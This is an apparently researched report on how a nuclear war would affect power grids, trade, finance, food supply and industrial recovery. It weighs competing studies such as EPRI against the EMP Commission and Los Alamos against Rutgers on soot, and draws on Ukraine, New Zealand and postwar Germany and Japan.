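The US Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2001 to assess the threat of an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) warns that a single attack could shut down a large part of the grid in the exposed area almost at once, and that the collapse could spread to grids beyond that area. Some critical components were no longer made in the United States and took up to a year to obtain even in normal times. Mabee (2018), in a filing to the federal energy regulator, quotes the Commission's warning that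 a long blackout "could result in the death of a large fraction of the American people". The Commission reasoned that fewer than 60 million Americans lived without modern infrastructure in the 1800s, and that they had the skills and tools to do so, which people today lack.

EPRI (2019) reached a milder conclusion after a three-year study that combined laboratory tests with attack scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Power Magazine, EPRI found that E1 and E3 together could black out a region but not the whole country. It expected minimal damage to large transformers and found no support for the idea of a national blackout lasting months or years.

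Earlier researchers had also disagreed about the transformers. Horton told the senators that in 1993 Oak Ridge National Laboratory had expected no significant damage, while in 2010 the consultancy Metatech concluded that a burst could damage up to 100 transformers. EPRI then simulated single bursts over eleven places in the United States. Hundreds or even thousands of transformers received currents above the level at which engineers recommend a closer look, but only 3 to 14 were at risk of damage from overheating, because E3 ends before most transformers get hot enough to fail. Horton warned against applying the result to solar storms, which last longer.

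EPRI has the stronger case on overheating because it modelled the heating in more detail than earlier researchers could. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about which systems each side counted. EPRI studied lines and substations but not power stations, local distribution or customers' equipment. Horton himself says in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything" and that nobody should conclude EPRI has solved the problem. The Commission also looked at telecommunications, fuel, transport, water and food, and argued that the grid's recovery would depend on how badly these systems were damaged.

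EPRI expected power to return about as quickly as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities had already installed protection against E1. In 2019 no regulation required civilian utilities to do so, according to George Baker, an engineer and advocate of such protection quoted in Power Magazine. EPRI was also unsure how damaged relays and generator controls would behave.

Both sides have incentives that could bias them. More than 60 utilities helped fund EPRI's project, and utilities would bear much of the cost and trouble of any new rules. Some of the project's critics work on defence against such attacks. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would keep policymakers from putting effective protection in place. Real tests can't settle the matter, because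 the last ones took place in the early 1960s, when grids contained very little of the electronics that E1 is now most likely to harm. An American test in 1962 put out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and Soviet tests over Kazakhstan reportedly damaged communications and power supplies.

The better-supported estimate is that one burst over a country otherwise at peace would cause a regional blackout. That estimate is a poor guide to a large war, which could involve several bursts and in which warheads would also destroy substations and fuel depots and kill the crews who repair them.

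### Ukraine's grid under attack

Ukraine offers the best modern evidence on whether engineers can keep a large grid running under repeated attack. UNN's *Four Years of Energy Warfare* (2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the country had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of dispatchable capacity (generation that operators can turn up on demand) before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. It lost 19 GW in the first year to occupation, damage and destruction. After new attacks on power stations in spring 2024, about 12 GW was left.

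Ukraine's electricity shortage was worst in early 2026. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* puts capacity in mid-January at roughly 11 GW, against demand of 18 GW, and reports that some areas had no power for 17 hours or more a day. Households had already been without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, more than a fifth of the year. Even so, the grid never failed completely. The Green Deal Ukraїna project, in a report covered by Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ станом на лютий 2026р здійснила майже 5,8 тис. атак на енергосистему*, attributes this to physical protection, fast repair, equipment stocks and the efforts of energy workers. Its interviewees estimated that critical facilities lacked 25% to 30% of the staff they needed.

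Ukraine made substantial repairs over the following summer. The energy ministry planned to restore 6.2 GW of 9 GW of lost capacity before the winter of 2026–27, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. UNN reports that in September 2026 Ukraine exported more than six times as much electricity as it imported, although demand is low in September. Heavy strikes then resumed. In October Kyiv's mayor said that the city's ability to generate electricity had been "destroyed" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*, 2026). Russia had by then begun to attack high-voltage lines as well as substations and power stations.

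In November DTEK, a large private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households, its highest monthly figure of the war, according to UA.NEWS's *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). Nearly 4 million of these were in the Odesa region, which had fewer than 2.5 million people before the war. The total must therefore count many homes several times, so it partly reflects repeated repairs. DTEK's networks chief said crews had repaired some sites dozens of times.

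Forecasts for the rest of the winter depend mainly on further attacks. The think tank DiXi Group expects a maximum shortfall of 2.57 GW if the weather is moderate and no significant generation is lost, 5.67 GW if attacks intensify, and 6.67 GW if a long cold spell comes at the same time (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*). The lowest figure excludes bottlenecks from damaged substations, which can leave a city without power even when the country has enough generation. The authorities restrict publication of capacity data, so all the capacity figures are rough, and *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) relies largely on news reports and social media.

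Ukraine is an imperfect guide to a nuclear war because it has had outside help. It joined the continental European grid in March 2022 and imported a record 4.4 million megawatt-hours in 2024. The IEA puts the limit on imports to Ukraine and Moldova together at 2,450 megawatts, according to РБК-Украина's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне*. That is about a third of the shortage in January 2026, so imports could cover only part of it. Ukraine also received money and parts, including more than €1.2 billion for energy security from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in 2025. In January 2026 Ukrainian energy companies had no spare power transformers left, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026), but they could still ask countries whose factories and railways were working. After a large nuclear war, many of those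 countries would need transformers themselves.

Russia's attacks also came over more than four years, which gave crews time to learn and repair one wave of damage before the next. Thousands of warheads could do more damage in a day, kill many of the crews and leave some sites too radioactive to enter. Ukraine's position is harder in one respect, because Russia keeps destroying what Ukrainian engineers repair. If a nuclear war ended quickly, crews could expect their repairs to last.

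### What protection would cost

Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $20 billion to harden the US grid against HEMP and solar storms, and scale it up to about $100 billion for the world. Protection against cyberattack would cost more. The US figure is a one-time cost of about $60 per person. Hardening every grid in the world might cost about as much as restoring and modernising Ukraine's energy sector over ten years, which UNN puts at nearly $91 billion. The US estimate is old, and the worldwide figure is only a rough scaling of it.

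Engineers can protect substations against E1 by shielding and grounding control cables, fitting surge protectors and filters, and modifying the buildings that house the controls. They can protect transformers against E3 by installing devices that block or reduce the steady currents it causes. These measures would not save a substation from a nearby warhead, so they help most in places that a war would otherwise leave intact. Utilities could begin with the stations and control centres needed to restart the grid, which would cost less than protecting everything.

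American utilities already pool some spare transformers. ICF's *Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2017) covers several sharing programmes, including STEP, which dates from 2006. Sharing saves money because the members need fewer spares between them than they would separately, but it only works if they don't all need one at once, as they would after a nuclear war. Standard designs would help more, because crews could then move a surviving transformer from a ruined area to wherever it was needed.

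A microgrid is a small local grid that can disconnect from the main one and run on its own generators, solar panels and batteries. In Ukraine, such equipment can keep hospitals, waterworks and individual factories running when the wider grid fails. UNN cautions that it needs fuel, spare parts and skilled staff, and can't fully replace large power stations. Бондаренко (2026) reports in *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* that even a record amount of new generation was too little for the winter, and that a former head of the national grid operator called the programme a failure in practice. E1 could also damage a microgrid's electronics, so one meant for use after a nuclear war would need its own shielding.

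Where diesel runs out, people could modify some engines to run on wood gas, which contains carbon monoxide and hydrogen and forms when wood burns with too little air. Drivers in Europe ran many vehicles this way during the Second World War. Denkenberger and colleagues think it may be feasible for some machines after a loss of industry. The amount of wood needed would limit its use. Small wood-gas generators typically need about a kilogram of dry wood for each kilowatt-hour, so one gigawatt of steady supply would take about 24,000 tonnes of wood a day, or a thousand truckloads. A ten-kilowatt generator for a village water pump would need about a quarter of a tonne a day.

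## Trade, finance and food outside the bombed countries

Even in a large nuclear war, most countries would not be bombed, but they would lose suppliers and customers. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, they would also lose part of their harvests. Blouin and colleagues include trade losses in their estimate that a US-Russia war would cut world industrial output by at least 20%. NTI found little other modelling of countries outside the fighting, so most of the evidence on trade and finance comes from much smaller shocks.

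### Suppliers, ships and money

Roughly 70% of international trade involves supply chains that cross several countries, and many firms keep small stocks because they expect parts to arrive as needed. A Brazilian factory that uses German pumps with American electronics could run short of pumps after a war that damaged only the United States. Exporters would suffer as well. If the factories that buy most of a Chilean mine's copper close, the mine has to cut production even though all its machines work, and its workers then spend less in local shops.

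The National Academies give examples of how far a local disruption can spread. In 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded more than 100,000 flights and cost airlines over $1.7 billion. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market. The same connections also let countries help each other, as when governments pledged more than $1.7 billion in aid after Pakistan's 2022 floods. A regional war would leave most donors and alternative suppliers unharmed, but after a large war many of the usual donors would need help themselves.

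Trade also depends on insured ships, because ports and lenders generally refuse to deal with uninsured vessels. According to NTI, most insurers exclude nuclear war from their standard policies because the losses could exceed what any of them could pay. Shipowners buy separate war cover, but a common London wording, the Institute War and Strikes Clauses, ends that cover automatically after a hostile nuclear detonation anywhere in the world. A single weapon could therefore leave many ships without war cover immediately. Governments could insure the ships themselves, as Britain and the United States did in both world wars, but they would need to set up the schemes quickly.

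Payments are another weak point. An exporter often ships grain only after a bank has promised to pay for it, and banks arrange most international payments through a messaging network called SWIFT. New York, London, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul are major financial centres in states that have nuclear weapons or rely on American ones for protection. The largest clusters of data centres are in Virginia, Beijing and London. Banks keep copies of their records in several places, and NTI accepts that cloud computing has made them more resilient, but every copy needs electricity and telecommunications. The EMP Commission expected a long failure of electronic payments to force people back to cash, and eventually to barter if recovery was slow. Foreign trade is difficult by barter, because an importer of insulin, for example, would have to find a manufacturer who wanted the goods it could offer in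 return.

Losses can also spread through credit. A 1982 study published by the Cato Institute, as summarised by NTI, predicted widespread loan defaults, unpaid wages and a collapse of American lenders. Foreign banks and pension funds that had lent to them would share those losses. Many central banks keep a large part of their reserves in US government bonds, and after a large war they would not know whether the United States would repay them. Even a country with full warehouses and working ports could then lack an accepted way to pay for imports.

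Estimates of financial contagion are scarce. The Existential Crunch essay *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, which Florian Jehn first wrote for a United Nations panel, cites work by Gajewski and colleagues suggesting that cascading financial losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so even $500 billion would be less than 0.5% of that. A loss of that size seems possible after a small war but much too low for one that destroyed New York.

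Market prices before a nuclear war are little help in estimating the damage it would do. NTI describes a 2022 University of Chicago study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which found that shares in firms based near likely targets fell relative to others, but the overall reaction was muted. Investors may have thought war unlikely, or they may have seen no point in a hedge if nobody would survive to pay them. Credit rating agencies also don't adjust for exposure to nuclear attack. They give New Zealand the same top-tier rating as the United Kingdom, although the United Kingdom could be among the first targets.

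Economists can't apply their climate change models to nuclear war without changing them. The National Academies explain that these models assume economies stay close to equilibrium and adapt gradually, whereas a war would disrupt trade, labour and food production all at once.

### From burning cities to a colder climate

Nuclear winter depends on fire. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings over a wide area, and the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in wind from all sides and sends hot air upwards. Burning wood, plastics, asphalt and oil give off black soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it over both hemispheres. The soot blocks some sunlight, so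 the surface cools and rainfall declines. Chemical reactions in the heated stratosphere also destroy ozone, which lets more ultraviolet (UV) light reach the ground as the soot clears.

A simplified formula shows what determines the amount of soot:

S = N × A × F × e × (1 − r)

S is the mass of soot that stays aloft, N is the number of fires, A is the area each one burns, F is the mass of fuel per unit of area, e is the share of the fuel that becomes soot, and r is the share of the soot that rain removes early on. Suppose that 100 weapons each burn 13 square kilometres, about the area that burned in Hiroshima. If 2% of the fuel becomes soot and rain removes a fifth of it, the fires would need about 240 kilograms of fuel per square metre to leave five million tonnes of soot aloft. A dense city of tall buildings might contain that much, but a suburb of detached houses would have far less.

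The usual figure for a small regional war is five million tonnes of soot. According to the National Academies, earlier studies found that this much could lower the average global temperature by up to 1.8°C and rainfall by up to 8%. The highest common estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 150 million tonnes. According to Existential Crunch, cooling would begin within weeks and be most severe two to three years after the war. The ocean would cool more slowly than the air, but its changes would last longer, and expanding sea ice could close some ports that are ice-free today.

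These figures assume that the weapons hit cities. In the National Academies' regional war scenario, the 20 warheads that fall in or near urban areas would produce about one million tonnes if each started a fire like those in the example above.

### The dispute over soot

Most of the higher estimates come from Alan Robock of Rutgers University and researchers who work with him. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published the main challenge to those estimates. They modelled the fireballs, the spread of fire and the climate response in an India-Pakistan war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. When they put five million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, their climate model showed about as much cooling as the earlier models. But their fire simulations produced only about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, most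 of it at altitudes where rain would remove it quickly, and none of the climate runs based on those fires produced a nuclear winter.

The Rutgers and Los Alamos groups largely agree about what soot would do in the stratosphere, but disagree about how well cities burn and how high the smoke rises. Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had based its fires on a suburban part of Atlanta with much less to burn than a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. They also argued that the simulation left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, which helps lift the plume. Reisner and colleagues replied that the Rutgers group's assumptions about fire were too pessimistic. Independent researchers can't easily rerun the Los Alamos calculations to settle the dispute, because the data and code are hard to obtain.

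The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 put as much as about a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and satellite instruments recorded part of it rising further as sunlight heated it. This supports self-lofting, but forest smoke contains much less black soot than smoke from burning oil and plastics, and a forest fire is a poor guide to how a city of concrete and glass would burn after a nuclear explosion had partly flattened it.

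The National Academies count fires among the least understood parts of the chain and did not endorse either side's soot estimate. They called for model comparison projects, in which several groups would run the same scenarios and see where their results diverge. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study* reports that, at the study's launch, the committee urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the range of possible outcomes.

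Both sides have commitments that could influence their assumptions. Los Alamos is part of the nuclear weapons programme, and Robock campaigns for disarmament. The strongest conclusion from their exchange is that a small regional war might cause little cooling, or enough cooling to damage harvests worldwide, depending on the targets and how they burn. The Los Alamos result is weaker evidence about a large war, because Reisner and colleagues did not simulate hundreds of warheads of 100 kilotons or more over cities, refineries and fuel depots.

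### What would happen to harvests

In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues used several crop models to simulate harvests after a war that put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reports that combined production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fell by about 12% in the first year, more than any recorded natural variation in those crops. Average losses over the first five years ranged from 3% to 16% for the main production systems, according to the National Academies. The largest losses were north of 30°N, which includes most of the United States, China and Europe.

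The effect of a 12% loss on people would depend heavily on trade. Gal Hochman and colleagues (2022) used an economic model in which farmers and buyers respond to prices. They assumed that trade continued and that the bombs did no damage beyond the cooling. In the model, the world's food supply fell by only a few per cent. Rich countries waste a lot of food and feed much of their grain to animals, so most could absorb such a loss. In poor countries, families who already spend most of their income on food could starve because of higher prices, even if the world as a whole had enough.

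Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) made nearly the opposite assumption, that international food trade would stop. They combined climate simulations with models of crops, livestock and fisheries to estimate how many people each country could feed at soot levels from 5 to 150 million tonnes. For the largest war, their method gives about 6 billion deaths from famine. The method assumes that people eat their food stocks in the first few months, waste nothing, slaughter half of their livestock in the first year, and eat some of the crops that would have fed the remaining animals.

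The method also assumes that food is shared unequally. If a country can produce enough food for 40% of its population, the calculation gives those people enough for normal activity and counts the other 60% as starving. Equal rationing would not help in that case, because nobody could survive for long on 40% of the food they need. But if a country had 90% of what it needed, equal rationing might keep almost everyone alive, and counting a tenth of the population as starving could overstate the deaths.

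According to Robock and colleagues, famine could threaten one to two billion people in smaller nuclear wars. Hochman and colleagues found a small fall in food supply. The two findings differ mostly over how they treat trade and distribution, so crop yields alone can't resolve the disagreement.

In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University checked one crop, maize, with a different model, simulating its growth at more than 38,000 locations. World production fell by 7% with five million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 150 million tonnes. In the worst case, damage from UV light raised the loss to 87%. The UV damage peaked six to eight years after the war. Planting varieties that mature faster increased harvests by about 10% compared with making no change, which would help after a small war but do little after a fall of 80%.

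Fishing could not make up the shortage. The National Academies cite a study by Kim Scherrer and colleagues in which 150 million tonnes of soot reduced the world's catch by 30%. If hungry countries fished harder in seas already overfished, the decline eventually reached 70%. Restoring fish stocks before a war would lessen the harm.

Agreement between the food studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them use the same climate simulations. No one has calibrated the crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, so researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, are growing plants under such light.

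### Export bans

Food exports can fall much faster than harvests, because governments usually feed their own people first. Suppose the exporting countries grow 30 million tonnes of a grain, eat 20 million and sell 10 million. If the harvest falls by 12% and they still eat 20 million, they have 6.4 million tonnes left to sell, a fall of 36%. A harvest loss of one third would end exports even without an export ban.

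Fear can cause a similar result without any harvest loss. In 2007–08, India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers. Importers rushed to buy what was left, and the world price roughly tripled within months, although the harvest was good. Each ban made sense for the country that imposed it, but together they worsened the shortage for everyone else. According to Existential Crunch, there is a high chance that bans would spread in the same way after a nuclear war, and on a much larger scale.

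Jehn and colleagues (2025) modelled the trade network for wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which supply about 60% of the calories people eat. They compared a war that released 37 million tonnes of soot with a worldwide loss of electricity and other infrastructure that reduced total yields by a similar amount. Most countries lost 50% to 100% of their food imports after the war, compared with 25% to 50% after the loss of infrastructure. The war cut imports more because cold does the most damage in the northern countries that export much of the world's grain, while the loss of infrastructure spread the damage more evenly.

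A study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues found that if trade continued and people adapted quickly, they could prevent many famine deaths, and possibly all of them, even after a severe nuclear winter. Farmers could move hardy crops to warmer regions, and others could grow seaweed or produce edible protein from microbes in tanks. ALLFED researchers have done much of this work and have an interest in showing that these measures could succeed. The physical argument is sound, but nobody has shown why governments that feared for their own food supply would keep exporting, or who would pay for the countries that could not afford to buy.

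### How lost industry and lost food reinforce each other

Farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and machine parts. Russia is one of the world's largest exporters of nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. A war could therefore reduce harvests in Brazil or Kenya even if smoke did not block sunlight there.

Jessica Mörsdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated how a worldwide loss of industrial inputs would affect yields of the four main crops. In the first phase, while farmers could ration their remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the fall would reach 35% to 48%. The regions with the most industrial farming would lose the most, while most African countries, where farmers use less fertiliser, would lose less.

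These losses don't simply add to the effects of cold. If the two effects multiplied, a 12% loss from cold and a first-phase loss of 15% to 37% would together reduce yields by about 25% to 45%. The combined loss could be smaller, because a crop stunted by cold can't make full use of fertiliser, and because a regional war would leave most fertiliser plants intact. It could be larger if farmers lacked the seed or fuel to switch to hardier crops.

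Less food can then reduce industrial output further. Hungry people work less, fall ill more often and leave cities to look for food. A government that can't feed its people may lose the ability to collect taxes, protect shipments or run a power grid. Factories then make even less fertiliser and fuel. Different researchers have modelled parts of this loop:

| Link | Who has modelled it | What the model leaves out |
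|---|---|---|
| Weapons to industrial output | Blouin and colleagues | Financial contagion and HEMP |
| Industrial inputs to yields | Mörsdorf and colleagues | Cooling |
| Soot to yields | Jägermeyr, Xia and Shi, each with colleagues | Shortages of fuel, fertiliser and labour |
| Yields to food trade | Jehn and colleagues | Most political decisions about exports |
| Food to labour and government | None of these studies | |
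| Reduced labour back to industrial output | None of these studies | |

*Nuclear Crash*, a 1987 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study described by NTI, comes closest to modeling a complete loop. It linked energy, transport and other sectors in a model of the US economy, and found that attacks on a few bottleneck industries could lead to mass starvation. The model covered only the US, as a country under attack, and did not include countries that had not been bombed.

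A simple calculation shows why the missing links matter. Suppose every 10% fall in industrial output reduces food production by 4%, and every 10% fall in food production reduces industrial output by 5%. Each round of this loop then adds a loss one-fifth the size of the one before, so an initial 20% fall in output grows to 25% and stops there. If each round added as much as the one before, the losses would keep growing until something else stopped them. The work of Mörsdorf and colleagues provides some basis for estimating the first effect. There is hardly any evidence on the size of the second, which probably rises sharply once people are close to starving. The National Academies write that the tipping points at which several failures together cause a society to break down remain "elusive".

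### New Zealand and Australia

Southern islands with large farm surpluses have the best chance of avoiding this loop. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2023) looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. The ocean around an island moderates the cooling, and most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere.

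Wilson, Marnie Prickett and Boyd estimated that New Zealand's main food exports contain about 3.9 times as much energy as its population eats. If production fell by 61%, these foods would still supply about one and a half times what people need. However, much of this food is milk powder, and the factories that dry milk need heat, electricity and spare parts.

Fuel would be the first serious problem. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. Boyd and colleagues calculated that its diesel stocks would last weeks under ordinary use and only months under strict rationing. Growing enough wheat to feed the whole population would need as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year in a normal climate, against 12.3 million for potatoes and 38.7 million for dairy. These are tiny amounts compared with what the country uses now. Farmers could produce enough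 biodiesel from canola if the refineries for it already existed. The government could probably prevent famine by reserving diesel for farms in the first week, but if it waited two months there might be none left.

Parts and medicines would run out more slowly but would be harder to replace. New Zealand generates most of its electricity from rivers, geothermal steam and wind, but it imports turbines, transformers and control electronics. Boyd and Wilson list its limited ability to make essential components among its main weaknesses, and Wilson and colleagues later added the loss of imported medicines. If a tenth of the country's remaining tractors broke down beyond repair each year, half would be gone in just under seven years. Mechanics could delay this by taking parts from scrapped machines.

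Australia has more industry than New Zealand. It mines coal and iron ore, makes steel, still has two oil refineries and exports most of its wheat. But it is an American ally and hosts a joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, so it is more likely than New Zealand to be a target. If it escaped attack, the two countries could trade food, steel and repair skills, which would relieve some of New Zealand's shortages. Neither makes advanced chips, and both import most of their medicines.

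A 2024 brief from the Toda Peace Institute, cited by NTI, is less hopeful about New Zealand, arguing that losing trade, finance, energy supplies and digital infrastructure at the same time would severely test even the most resilient societies. Boyd and Wilson largely agree, warning that critical failures could lead to rapid social breakdown. The food estimates are fairly solid, but it is a matter of judgement whether the government could ration fuel and keep order once banks, phones and supermarkets stopped working. Its ability to do so would depend heavily on plans made before the war.

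### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly voted on 24 December 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, whose remit includes global socioeconomic systems as well as climate, health and agriculture (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The UN's last study of the subject dates from 1988. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, has pointed out that it ignored how the effects of even a limited war would spread through a highly connected economy (Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*).

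The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts to a UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, including Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist from Los Alamos (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*). They first met in September 2025. The panel's chair told member states that it had split into three working groups (Cetto, 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). One covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, and another covers the direct effects on people, ecosystems and farming. The third covers economic, financial and political effects, including failures that spread between power, transport and other infrastructure.

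By April 2026 Nakamitsu referred to the panel as having twenty members. The UN's conference timetable listed panel sessions in Geneva on 14 and 18 September 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the work as still under way in November. The panel is due to submit its report to the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

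## How quickly damaged industry recovers

Germany and Japan after 1945 are the usual evidence that an industrial country can recover from enormous damage. Bombing had burned out the centres of their largest cities, yet within about ten years each was producing more than it had before. They are the natural comparison for a nuclear war that leaves a government in place and much of the population alive, but recovering from a war that destroyed both would be a different problem.

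### Recovery after 1945

In 1946 Japan's mines and factories produced about 30% as much as in the mid-1930s, and they passed that level in about 1951. Western Germany's industrial output was still about half its 1936 level in the spring of 1948, but it passed that level in about 1950.

One reason industry recovered quickly after the war is that bombing had stopped more of it than it had destroyed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that German arms production kept rising until mid-1944. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from the town of Schweinfurt, but attacks on the plants there had no measurable effect on essential war production. Managers dispersed the machines, drew down stocks and redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings. Attacks on railways and canals late in the war disrupted the economy much more, but a railway was quicker to repair than an industry was to rebuild.

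Japan's cities suffered more. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed about half of the median city's built-up area. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), tested whether cities whose share of the national population fell between 1940 and 1947 regained it afterwards. In their regression, a coefficient of 0 would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 that they were fully reversed. For growth up to 1960, the coefficient was −1.05. After controlling for each city's prewar growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical bombed city was back on its prewar growth path within 20 years.

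In a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained the specific industries it had lost. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* summarises work by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that West German cities recovered in much the same way but East German ones did not. East Germany had central planning and also lost industrial plant to Soviet reparations, so the contrast doesn't isolate a single cause.

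These results measure each city's recovery relative to the rest of its country. A city that kept its share of a shrinking population would count as fully recovered, so the results can't show how fast a nation regains its output.

Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered mainly because bombing had not changed what made their locations attractive, such as a harbour, a river or flat land. Reconstruction subsidies explain little, accounting for less than one percentage point of the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, which ranged from 55% to 96%. Returning refugees probably explain more, because only about 1% of the population had died in the average city with casualties. Davis and Weinstein reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to trend, although the bombs had immediately killed at least 21% and 8.5% of their people. This is a good but incomplete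 reply, because several million Japanese were coming home from overseas and had to settle somewhere.

*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later study of Hiroshima, suggests another explanation. It reports that the pattern of homes and jobs within the city returned to its prewar state within five years, although the bomb had completely destroyed the centre and spared the outskirts. In its model, people and firms gain from being close to one another, so those who expect the centre to revive have a reason to move back early. But *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that survivors of a nuclear war might expect another attack and see no reason to rebuild cities that would be obvious targets.

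Germany's first three postwar years show that industry can stagnate even when its plant survives. In *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a review for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, Hill (1987) blames economic policy for much of the stagnation. The occupying powers kept the Nazi regime's price controls, which held legal prices close to those of 1936. They also taxed earnings heavily and left far more money in circulation than the available goods could absorb. Factories couldn't cover their costs at legal prices, workers had little to spend their wages on, and people turned to barter. In June 1948 the authorities replaced the currency, lifted direct controls and revised the tax system, and production rose steeply. Some of the sudden improvement probably came from hoarded stock reaching the shops.

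The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this episode for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He accepted that Allied restrictions and social disorder had also held Germany back, but thought the lack of a functioning currency mattered more. In *Economic Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1965), he expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but concluded that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

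### The race for viability

Economic viability is the condition in which survivors produce essentials faster than they use up their stocks. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, worked out what it would take. Sidney Winter, also at RAND, required an economy to do three things without outside aid. It had to keep its workers fit and willing to work, meet fixed commitments such as defence and care for disabled people, and maintain its plant and stocks. The least plant that could do this satisfies

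L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of plant and equipment, and f is output per worker, which rises with equipment per worker but by less and less. On the right, c is what each worker needs, d is the share of plant that wears out in each period, and R is the government's fixed commitments. Call the solution K*. A country with more plant than K* can invest the surplus and grow. With exactly K* it stagnates, and with less it declines, unless it has stocks to live on while it rebuilds.

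Stocks S would last S ÷ cL periods if they met all the workers' needs. For example, 30 million tonnes of food would last 15 months if people ate two million tonnes a month. During that time, all factory output could go into repairs and fixed commitments. Winter called the process a race between rebuilding plant and running out of stocks.

A small difference in repair speed can determine whether stocks last until production meets survivors' needs. Suppose survivors need 100 units of essentials a month, produce 60 in the first month and hold 200 in stock. The table compares repairs that raise monthly output by five units each month with repairs that raise it by four.

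| Month | Output if repairs add 5 | Stock left | Output if repairs add 4 | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 160 | 60 | 160 |
| 4 | 75 | 70 | 72 | 64 |
| 7 | 90 | 25 | 84 | 4 |
| 8 | 95 | 20 | 88 | 0, and 8 units short |

With the faster repairs, output reaches 100 in the ninth month and the country still has 20 units left. With the slower ones, the stock runs out in the eighth month. The initial gap matters even more. If output started at 20 instead of 60 and rose by five a month, the country would need 680 units of stock to reach viability rather than 180, because the shortage would be larger and last longer.

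*The Effects of Nuclear War* describes what could happen if stocks in the United States ran out before production recovered. People would have to consume less, which would probably reduce production and force consumption down again. This decline might not stop until it reached the "economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, and that survivors would probably have enough equipment and could salvage raw materials from the ruins.

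OTA expected the worst problems to be organisational. People would hesitate to leave for work if looters might empty their homes, and trade would shrink if the roads were unsafe. Employers would need an accepted way to pay. A government would want to know what stocks had survived, but owners would hide them for fear of confiscation, and people would be unlikely to repair a factory whose ownership was in doubt. OTA thought the Soviet government could probably keep control through rationing, internal passports and its command of transport. Even so, if the Soviet economy failed to reach viability, as many people could die as in the attack itself. OTA judged that an attack on nuclear forces alone would not threaten economic viability in either country.

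### Why Cold War models predicted recovery

Researchers published more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most of them predicted that the US economy would recover. Many used input-output tables with surviving capacity as a limit. For each industry i, the model required

Σ a<sub>ij</sub>X<sub>j</sub> + F<sub>i</sub> ≤ X<sub>i</sub>

where X<sub>i</sub> is the industry's output, a<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of its product that industry j needs for each unit it makes, and F<sub>i</sub> is what remains for households, government and investment. A computer then searched for the pattern of production that gave the largest total. The answer was therefore the best that survivors could do if nobody wasted anything, which is a long way from a forecast.

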